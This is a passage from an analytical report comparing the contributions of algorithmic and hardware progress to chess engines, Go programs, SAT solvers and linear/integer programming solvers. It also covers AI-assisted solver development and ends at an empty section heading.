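Christiano later used Hippke's data on Stockfish 8 to make his own comparison with Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner. With the old software and modern hardware, it could have cut spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Together these factors multiply to more than 50,000, so on these figures algorithms account for less than log 50 / log 50,000, or 36%, of the gains.

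Christiano also asked how much hardware and software progress each help a team reach the strength of 2015 engines. By this measure, software appears much more important, because in practice no amount of extra compute brings the old program up to that level.

Both answers are right because the gain from better software depends on the level of play. A machine that does 1,000 times more computation per dollar does so for any engine at any strength, but the compute saved by better software grows with the target strength. At the strength of 1995, modest amounts of compute add many points to both programs, and Fritz can make up for its weaker methods with 50 times more compute. The new engine can reach the strength of 2015 with extra compute, while the old one levels off below it. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same problem with easy and hard targets in image recognition. In Christiano's terms,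 the first comparison measures better software alone, and the second adds the software's adaptation to bigger computers.

One reader of the comparison suggested a rough formula for how the balance shifts over time. Suppose that the gain from compute C flattens so quickly that strength grows only with the logarithm of its logarithm, and that software adds a steady amount each year. If constants are ignored, strength at time t is ln(ln C) + t. Compute grows exponentially, so ln C can be replaced by t:

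strength = ln t + t

rate of progress = 1/t + 1

The term 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more at first, the two are equal at t = 1, and software contributes more after that. The reader fitted the formula to the graph by eye, so it can't be used to date the crossover. But it shows how an even split between hardware and software could be a temporary stage in chess progress.

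### Neural evaluation and the compute spent on training

Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly because it came before the switch to neural networks. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins and no losses. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a network that had trained by playing against itself. Volunteers then built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's developers kept their fast search and added a much smaller network, called an NNUE, which can update its evaluation with little computation after each move. *PAWN* (2026) traces this design to engines for shogi, or Japanese chess, in 2018. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), Stockfish 12, the first official release with such a network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11.

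Those 130 points came partly from the large amount of compute used to train the network before the game began, even though the computer and the time per move were the same. Hippke's measurements leave out this training compute, so they don't show a shift like the one Jones measured in Hex.

According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), generating games takes by far the most compute in training a system like AlphaZero, since the network typically has to run hundreds of times for each position. The Leela training run that supplied the paper's data used 600 evaluations per move. Stockfish benefits from this work too. The release notes for Stockfish 18, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates to 31 January 2026, report that its networks were trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. If each position had taken 600 evaluations,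 the data would have required more than 60 trillion runs of a Leela network.

Hippke's 62.5% for software's share includes some progress that came from training, because Stockfish 13 has a neural network and Stockfish 3 doesn't. At the 63 points per doubling that he measured for Stockfish 3, the 130 points from the first network are worth about two doublings of compute. Subtracting those two from software's five doublings leaves three, the same number as hardware's. This adjustment is rough, because the 130 points and the 63 come from different tests. It would also be wrong to credit the network to hardware alone, since people had to invent it and the training method.

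Strictly separating software progress from hardware progress would be hard for older engines too, because programmers used computing power to improve the software. Regan notes that they had come to set the weights in hand-written evaluations by massive automated testing. The Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 proposed changes a year, according to Monroe and colleagues. Testing on this scale affects estimates of the returns to research effort as well as the division of credit between software and hardware. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than the makers of the old engine could have afforded. Otherwise, he argued, the results could greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

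Neural engines also depend more on modern machines. Hippke estimated that Leela would play at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the compute. Some of the larger networks wouldn't run on such a machine. Christiano distinguishes better software from software adapted to bigger computers, and neural evaluation is partly each.

A well-trained network can play chess well even without searching ahead through possible moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a DeepMind network that reached a rating of 2,895 this way in fast games on the website Lichess.

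Researchers can still isolate algorithmic progress between neural engines by holding the training data fixed. Monroe and colleagues did this with small networks that represented the geometry of the board in different ways. A network using their new method was 83 Elo points stronger than a standard one of about the same size, and a smaller network using the new method matched the standard one while using about 60% of the compute. In the full Leela engine, their large network added more than 100 points over an older network with nearly the same number of parameters. This second comparison isolates the effect of the method less well, because the older network came from a separate training effort. Versions of Leela with the new design later beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

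Stockfish has kept improving too. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in the team's own tests, and version 18 had gained up to 46 over version 17. Elo has become a poor way to compare these gains with gains from hardware. In a forum thread from March 2026, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass wrote that a doubling of speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost none for the top engines. If so, hardware's share of progress measured in Elo would be close to zero, but only because the best engines now draw so often.

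Speedups avoid that problem. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 17, from 2024, can analyse games at least 6 times faster than version 14, from 2021, at roughly the same quality. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have become about 2.8 times faster in those three years, for a combined gain of about 17-fold. Algorithms' share is then log 6 / log 17, or about 63%, almost the same as in Hippke's test. The figure of 6 comes from the developers, and it too leaves out the compute used to train the networks.

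## What do Go programs show?

Chess programs improved for decades by refining one basic method, searching ahead and scoring the positions they reached. Go programs changed their method twice, with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and neural networks about ten years later. Each change altered how much stronger a faster machine could make a program.

### Ranks, and why chess methods failed

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who surrounds more of the board wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. The difference between two amateur ranks is roughly the number of extra stones, or handicap, the weaker player needs for an even game. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with smaller steps. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*,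 a record of matches between programs and people, counts each professional grade as a third of a stone. That puts the top professionals at about 9 dan on the amateur scale.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) say in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that Go was so hard for computers because it has an enormous number of possible lines of play and its positions are difficult to evaluate. The first player can choose any of 361 points. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, a search of a million positions reaches fewer than 5 plies ahead, compared with about 8 in chess. A program can't evaluate a position by counting pieces, because a group of stones may be worth a lot or nothing depending on whether it survives, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to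 2006.

### One stone a year

Grace estimates that Go programs still gained about one stone a year for three decades. Her best early evidence is the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000 and matched the winner of a computer tournament against strong young trainees. It offered larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. Programs in the challenge improved by slightly less than a stone a year, and the progress was uneven. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and at another point stayed the same for three years. In 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, played three trainees with an 11-stone handicap and beat two of them, which suggests that it played at about 6 kyu.

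Later evidence comes from KGS, an online Go server where programs play people. Zen19, a version of one of the leading programs, gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Ratings from KGS tournaments and a list on the Go wiki Sensei's Library show a similar pace, though they come from the same server and so aren't independent checks. The estimates for the 1980s are mostly educated guesses. The programmer David Fotland, who supplied some of them, warns that programs of that time rarely played in human tournaments.

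None of these records controls for hardware. Grace found no hardware data for the Ing challenge. Programs on KGS could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use more powerful ones for important competitions. The improvement of one stone a year therefore reflects better programs, faster chips and bigger budgets.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search avoids evaluating unfinished positions. The program plays a quick, partly random game from the current position to the end and records who won. After thousands of these simulated games, or playouts, the moves that led to more wins are probably the better ones. The program also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and runs more playouts for those that have done well or have hardly been tested. Different processors can run playouts at the same time, so extra hardware became useful again.

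Grace reports two sets of measurements of how the number of playouts affects playing strength, one on the program Pachi and the other on MoGo and FatMan. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of playouts added about 100 Elo points. The gains shrank as the number of playouts grew. MoGo, a leading program in 2008, needed only 64 playouts to match the much weaker FatMan with 1,024. MoGo therefore used one-sixteenth as many playouts, but not necessarily one-sixteenth as much compute, because one program's playouts may take longer than another's.

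### How firm is "around half"?

Grace says that the gains from hardware are "consistent with accounting for around half of all progress" in Go. She doesn't show the calculation, but it must have roughly this form:

hardware's share = (Elo per doubling × doublings per year) / (Elo per stone × stones per year)

If each doubling of computing power adds 100 Elo points and computing power doubles every two years, hardware adds 50 points a year. If programs improve by one stone a year, hardware accounts for half of the improvement when a stone is worth 100 Elo points, but only a quarter when it is worth 200. Grace gives no rate for converting stones to Elo points. If computing power instead doubles every 14 months, as AI Impacts estimated for computation per dollar, hardware's share at 100 points per stone rises to 86%. Growing budgets would raise that share further.

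The figure of 100 points per doubling comes from programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, but most of the three-decade trend came before that method. In the early 2000s a doubling added little, so hardware's direct share of the improvement must have been much smaller. After 2006 hardware contributed more because the algorithm had changed. A single share for the whole period doesn't show that hardware's contribution depended on the algorithm, and the Go data to 2013 are only precise enough to put that share somewhere between a quarter and most of the improvement.

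### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, by five games to none. Until then, the best programs had played only at amateur level, according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016).

AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network to the tree search. A policy network picks out plausible moves, so the search can ignore most of the board, and a value network estimates who is winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that a later program of this family, KataGo, uses to choose which move to explore next. It takes the move with the highest value of

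V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of playouts the move has had, and N is the total for all moves in the position. V favours moves that have led to good predicted results so far. The second term favours moves with a high P and relatively few playouts.

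AlphaGo's networks were an algorithmic advance. Even without looking ahead, they played about as well as the leading Monte Carlo programs, which simulated thousands of games. But AlphaGo also had far more hardware than its rivals. It used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui, while programs at an event in November 2014 had run on laptops with two cores. In DeepMind's tests, changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000. Most of the extra hardware came from a bigger budget, since chips had hardly changed in a year.

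AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned only by playing itself. Its network guides a search, which finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had played the champion Lee Sedol. After three days of training, it beat that version 100–0. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the earlier version used 48.

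The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) says that AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor with less computing power. That is right for the compute used in play, but it isn't established for training. Hernandez and Brown say they lacked the information to compare AlphaGo Zero's training with that of the Lee Sedol version. AlphaGo Zero's training clearly used a lot of compute. According to Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, it was the largest experiment in OpenAI's data, at the top of the 300,000-fold rise in training compute since 2012.

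AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, partly by giving up advantages specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned every position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo in eight hours. But it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and one TPU would need about four and a half years to do the same work. The fully trained AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

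### Did AlphaGo arrive early?

The stone-a-year trend implied that a program would beat a professional sooner than the ten years or more that many people expected. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, slightly later than Yamashita predicted.

Progress slowed after 2011, however, so a forecast made just before AlphaGo would have given a later date. In January 2016 Facebook's program Darkforest held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan. At one stone a year, programs would have needed another two to four years to reach 9 dan. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. The paper's main evidence that programs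 had passed him for good is that a new version won 89 of 100 games that October against the one that beat him.

AlphaGo was a few years ahead of the recent trend, partly because of investment. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs, whereas DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people and a large cluster of computers. The old trend described what small teams could do with modest machines, and nobody had measured what a large company could do.

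### Training becomes cheaper

Once programs had reached superhuman strength, researchers could ask how much compute it took to get there again. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less training compute. AlphaZero's full run used about 4.4 times less compute, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

They put the gap between the two systems at about a year, though DeepMind first described the systems only two months apart. They also caution that the result reflects one group's work over a short period. The comparison may also mix two versions of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's paper compares AlphaZero with the version that had trained for three days, but says AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for far longer. If the compute estimate covers the longer run, which seems likely because OpenAI listed AlphaGo Zero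 as the largest experiment of its time, the estimated 8-fold saving is too high.

KataGo provides better evidence, because Wu compares it with a system that trained on the same type of chip. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years of training and won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about 50 times less computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo's improvement over such systems as "several orders of magnitude", but Wu's own figure is less than two orders of magnitude.

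Some of KataGo's methods could work in many games. For example, each self-play game gives the network only one result for learning to predict the winner, so KataGo plays most moves after a quick search in order to finish more games. It searches thoroughly on about a quarter of its turns and learns which moves to choose from those. Other methods are specific to Go. KataGo learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so after a loss, training can correct its judgement of the area it misread.

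Wu tested six groups of changes by removing each in turn from a two-day training run:

| Change removed | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discarding the bad ones | 1.25× |
| Letting the network use information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
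| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

These multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspects the true product is higher, because several of the changes were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. The first four changes, which don't depend on the rules of Go, account for a factor of 3.6.

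Even if chips had doubled in speed between the two projects, a 50-fold saving would mean that algorithms contributed 85% of the combined gain. That is far above Grace's figure of half, but ELF OpenGo reproduced a new method, and nobody had yet tried hard to reduce the compute it needed. Wu's comparison with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained for years, gives a saving of only about 10-fold. The savings also may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which took KataGo as its closest model, warns that the best way to divide compute in Go may not be the best in chess.

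### Hex and the price of a smaller search

The comparisons of training compute leave out the compute used during play. Jones measured the trade-off between the two in Hex and found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search. He used one algorithm throughout, so his results show the effect of compute alone.

In Hex, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, a player with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds are the same if each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins. Training in Hex may therefore amount to collecting strategies and using the best one, though he says the match could be a coincidence. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024)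 reports that Neumann and Gros later found a similar relationship between compute and strength in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones had expected search to be a poorer substitute for training than it proved to be. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Search can replace training only up to a point, because the strength of any one trained network levels off as its search grows. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) found a formula that could extrapolate one of these curves, but it used Jones's data, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds elsewhere.

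If his exchange rate held in Go, about 8 times as much training would be enough to cut the compute needed for play 12-fold, from the Lee Sedol version's 48 TPUs to AlphaGo Zero's 4, with no improvement in the algorithm. The rate may well be different, because Go is a much larger game than Hex on a 9 by 9 board. But without a figure for the training compute of the Lee Sedol version, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from longer training.

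## Have SAT solvers gained more from better code or faster machines?

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. Solvers are easier to compare than Go programs because traditional ones need no training, and regular competitions since 2002 have run them on shared machines and published the results. Researchers can measure solvers' progress in seconds of running time rather than rating points.

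The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause offers alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

1. A is false, or B is true.
2. A is false, or B is false.
3. A is true, or C is true.

Making A false and C true satisfies all three clauses, whatever B is. If a fourth clause required C to be false, no combination would work. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so three variables allow only eight, but engineers who use solvers to check chips and software produce formulas with millions of variables. No known method is fast on every formula, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) notes that formulas from real applications tend to be much easier than random ones.

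### How a solver works

In the early 1990s the leading method was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when a clause fails. If it first guesses that C is false, clause 3 forces A to be true, clause 1 then forces B to be true, and clause 2 fails. The solver then goes back and makes C true.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which took over in the late 1990s, adds a step that finds the cause of the failure. Here, clauses 1 and 2 can never both hold while A is true, whatever the value of C. A CDCL solver adds a new clause, "A is false", and never tries making A true again. This saves almost no work in such a small formula, but in a large one, a DPLL solver could run into the same contradiction under thousands of different combinations of earlier guesses. João Marques-Silva and Karem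 Sakallah introduced this kind of clause learning in their solver Grasp in 1996. Chaff, from 2001, made the method much faster, partly by checking a clause only when one of two chosen entries in it becomes false.

Developers later added ways of simplifying the formula. Combining clauses 1 and 2, for example, eliminates B and yields "A is false" before the solver has guessed anything. A program that simplified formulas this way before searching won the 2005 competition by a wide margin. PrecoSAT, which won in 2009, also simplified the formula during the search. The organisers of the SAT Competition (2026) credit the field's progress to refined implementation as well as to new algorithms and better heuristics (rules of thumb for choices such as which variable to guess next).

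### Competition times from 2007 to 2011

Grace compared the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one program had solved. She then took the fastest time for each problem in each year. The organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009 and somewhat different ones in 2011, so most of the gain must have come from software.

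On average, a problem took 35% less time to solve after two years, or 19% less per year. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithms account for about 38% of the combined gain. But some problems took almost as long as before, some took almost no time, and a few took two to ten times longer. The annual reduction was 13% between 2007 and 2009 and 36% between 2009 and 2011. Harder problems gained more, with times falling by 24% a year for problems that originally took more than 100 seconds and by 9% a year for those that took less than a second.

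The average of 19% probably understates the speedup. Grace weights the problems as if each had taken the same time in the earlier competition, which she points out gives too much weight to problems that some program happened to solve unusually quickly that year. Averaging times instead of speedups also lowers the estimate. If three problems now take 90%, 50% and 10% of their former times, the average is 50%, which implies a twofold speedup. The geometric mean of the three speedups, which is the right average for a share based on logarithms, is 2.8. Grace's ratios of later to earlier times were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from the few problems that became slower. A perfectly even spread would mean a typical speedup of 2.7 in two years, compared with 2 for hardware. The problems that became slower reduce that figure, so a share of about half for software is plausible.

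Developers might have tuned their programs to repeated problems, since the organisers publish them. Grace could check this with random problems, which the organisers generate afresh each time. She had only 25 types to compare, and the annual reduction was 12% for the quicker problems of each type and 29% for the slower ones. Tuning to known problems therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gain.

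Examples chosen after the fact show far larger gains. Marques-Silva collected some to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, including a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a speedup of about 180,000-fold in seven years, whereas Grace's average rate would give about 4.5-fold. It isn't clear what hardware produced Marques-Silva's figures, but faster hardware could account for only a small part of such a gain.

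Selection explains only part of the contrast, because the examples also cover an earlier period, when CDCL was replacing DPLL. In a later comparison by Marques-Silva, the same problem took 311 seconds with a solver from 1994, 0.02 seconds with Grasp and 0.03 seconds with a solver from 2008. Almost the whole gain came with Grasp, and twelve more years of research brought no further speedup on that problem. Even in these favourable collections, no solver from 1994 to 2008 finished the problem c6288 within the time limit.

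### New solvers on an old machine

Fichte and colleagues carried out a swap test with 200 problems and a limit of 900 seconds for each. Their old machine, from 1999, had a Pentium III processor running at 467 MHz. The new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. They chose three old solvers and three new ones and counted how many problems each could solve on each machine:

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine | Gain from hardware |
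|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The new solvers on the old machine each solved 77 to 106 problems, with an average of 94. The old solvers on the new machine each solved 71 to 93, with an average of 80. On average, then, better software helped modestly more than faster hardware, but the two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

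Faster hardware helped some solvers far more than others. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve 3 more problems and siege 56 more. A test with only Grasp and Glucose would have favoured software by 106 problems to 76, while one with only siege and MapleSat would have favoured hardware by 93 to 77. MapleSat was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though they suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

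New software and new hardware also made each other more effective. Better software added an average of 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one. The Shapley value averages these two figures, crediting software with 76 of the 138 extra problems that new solvers on the new machine solved compared with old solvers on the old machine, or 55%. Using the pooled results instead gives exactly 50%. Both percentages are shares of the extra problems solved, not of speedups.

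Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without optimizing for particular hardware, which makes the methods easier to compare. Knuth's DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so faster hardware didn't help it. His CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. But with preprocessing, the DPLL solver solved 45 on the new machine, more than the CDCL solver did on the old one.

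Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have been at least as important as hardware for SAT solving. Their result doesn't support a stronger claim, because the pooled scores are tied and several design choices could have favoured either side. All three old solvers already used clause learning, so the test leaves out the largest known change in method. Satz, a 1998 DPLL solver without clause learning, solved only 9 problems on the new machine. The test also captured only part of twenty years of hardware progress, because each solver ran on one processor core and was limited to 512 MB of memory on a machine that had 128 GB. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often used this set for tuning, which may have favoured the newer solvers.

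Some of the answers were also wrong. Fichte and colleagues did not check them, so *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus". On one problem that has no solution, zChaff reported finding one within 0.1 seconds without making a single guess, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found nine conflicting answers from the old solvers on the new machine, not counting problems that only zChaff claimed to have solved, and seven from the new solvers on another old computer. They say that correcting the errors makes software look much better. If so, software would come out ahead in the pooled results instead of tying, but they give no corrected scores.

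### The SAT Museum and the missing breakthrough

Biere and colleagues repaired old solvers before comparing them. Some had fixed limits on input size, and zChaff contained code that didn't work properly on 64-bit machines. Their collection, which they call a museum, has 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, nearly all of them competition winners. They ran every solver on the same type of 2016 machine, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The 2,000 problems came from six competitions, held in 2002, 2011 and each year from 2019 to 2022. This time no two solvers gave contradictory answers.

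On all six sets of problems, recent solvers generally solved more than older ones. All the solvers ran on the same hardware, so the gains came from software. The experiment doesn't show what faster machines would have added, so it can't be used to calculate the shares of progress due to software and hardware.

The Museum's data show two large jumps in SAT solver performance since the early 2000s, among smaller gains in most years. The first came around 2006 with preprocessing. The second appears in 2016 on the older problem sets and in 2019 on the sets from 2021 and 2022. Biere and colleagues attribute the second jump to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts from a complete assignment and improves it by small changes. They wanted to refute a claim, made by Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and by Sakallah in 2023, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough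 in close to two decades.

Another researcher, Laurent Simon, had suggested that recent competitions select problems in a way that favours new solvers, and that the progress might not show up on the 2011 problems, but it did. Biere and his three co-authors on the Museum have an interest in the result, as one of their reviewers pointed out. All four have taken part in the SAT Competition or helped to run it, and Biere wrote several of the winning solvers. The two main critics also have a stake, since they invented the method that later solvers refine.

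Tuning is a more serious problem for the Museum. Developers test new ideas on problems from past competitions, so a 2022 solver has an advantage over the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems. The 2022 winner, which built on the 2021 winner, did better on those problems. But on the 2022 problems, which were new to both, the 2021 winner ranks first in the Museum's chart. Some of the year-to-year progress may therefore be tuning. Tuning is a less likely explanation for the long-term gains, because they also appear on the 2002 problems, which developers were unlikely to be using twenty years later.

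The two sides are partly talking about different things. Biere and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the view that there was no major *progress*, but the critics had denied a major *breakthrough*. Solvers have clearly improved since the early 2000s, though the winners still use CDCL. The Museum shows no gain comparable to the 15,000-fold one that Grasp brought on Marques-Silva's example.

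Competition gains also don't always carry over to other uses. Many applications call a solver repeatedly on a series of related formulas. In 2021, Marques-Silva and two co-authors compared competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat, a much older solver, in this kind of use. They found that the winners improved on MiniSat in only two families of optimisation problems. On a different task that also involves repeated calls, Biere and colleagues found that the modern solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

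### AI-written improvements

The 2025 competition suggests how little a single year can add. Biere's group had won the main track in 2024 with its solver Kissat. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that the group entered essentially the same version again. Kissat solved 321 of the 400 problems and came second, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327. It found solutions to ten more problems than Kissat but proved four fewer to have no solution.

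AE-Kissat-MAB was a version of Kissat that language models had modified. Its developers, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), describe the method in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*. Three models analysed strategies, proposed new ones and wrote the code, and most of their changes were to a single function.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Maryland gave AI much more freedom in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). They started from five 2024 solvers and let language models plan and make changes anywhere in the code. After each round, a cluster of 800 processing nodes tested the result on the 2024 problems, and the system automatically discarded versions that crashed or gave wrong answers. The AI's solver overtook the 2025 winner on those problems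 after about 50 rounds, and the process continued to round 70.

Yu and colleagues then tested their best three solvers on the 2025 problems, which had not been used to develop them. The solvers solved 344 to 347 problems, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for Kissat on the same hardware. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* points out that AI had helped to write AE-Kissat-MAB too. As with Stockfish, the new code is partly a product of the computing power used to develop it.

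For 2026 the organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The regular winner of the main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula so the solver doesn't have to search equivalent cases separately. It solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob. This total can't be compared with the previous year's 327 because the organisers change the problems.

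In the same competition, the current solver Mallob solved about as many problems with a time limit one fifth as long when it ran on 25 times as many cores. It solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds each on 800 cores.

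## How much faster did algorithms make linear and integer programming?

Linear programming (LP) is a way of choosing quantities to make a total, such as profit, as large as possible within fixed limits. Airlines, factories and power companies use it to plan much of their work. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some of the quantities must be whole numbers. The best-known claim that algorithms have improved far more than machines is based on a test of one LP model.

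### A small planning problem

Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets. A table takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of timber, and earns $500. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and earns $400. Each week the workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of timber. If it makes t tables and c cabinets, the LP is:

maximise 500t + 400c

labour: 6t + 4c ≤ 24

timber: t + 2c ≤ 6

t ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0

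The best answer is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earn $2,100. If only whole cabinets and tables can be sold, t and c must be whole numbers, and problems with this restriction are generally much harder to solve. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet earns $1,900, but 4 tables and no cabinets earn $2,000.

On a graph of t against c, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and the best LP answer lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Here it could start at no tables or cabinets, move to 4 tables, and then to 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, where it would stop because both neighbouring corners earn less. Interior-point methods, which became popular after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the shape instead. They usually take far fewer steps on large problems, but each step requires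 solving a large system of equations.

MILP solvers use LP repeatedly in a method called branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets 1.5 cabinets. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with at least 2 cabinets and one with at most 1. The first branch earns at most $1,800. In the second, the LP gives 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, so the solver splits that branch again, into at most 3 tables ($1,900) and at least 4 ($2,000). No other branch can beat $2,000, so 4 tables is the best plan. This example took five LPs, but a large problem can take millions.

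Cutting planes, or cuts, reduce branching. A cut is an extra limit that excludes a fractional answer without excluding any whole-number plan. Adding an eighth of the labour limit to a quarter of the timber limit gives t + c ≤ 4.5. Since the workshop makes a whole number of items, t + c can be at most 4. With that limit added, the first LP gives 4 tables, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, describes which methods drove the speedups. Interior-point methods transformed LP in the 1990s, and simplex methods unexpectedly kept pace. MILP solvers benefited from faster LP, especially from a version of the simplex method that restarts efficiently after the solver adds a constraint. Commercial MILP solvers relied mainly on branch and bound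 until 1998, although Ralph Gomory had published cutting-plane algorithms in 1957. CPLEX's developers then worked through the theory that had accumulated.

Bixby gives the example of a supply-chain problem. In 1997 CPLEX examined 489,870 branches and took 58 minutes. Ten years later it added 215 cuts, examined 12 branches and took 0.63 seconds. He doesn't state the hardware for either run, but a faster machine wouldn't have reduced the number of branches. Much of this progress came from implementing old ideas, so the speedups of the late 1990s are a poor guide to how quickly researchers were finding new ones.

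### The 43,000-fold claim

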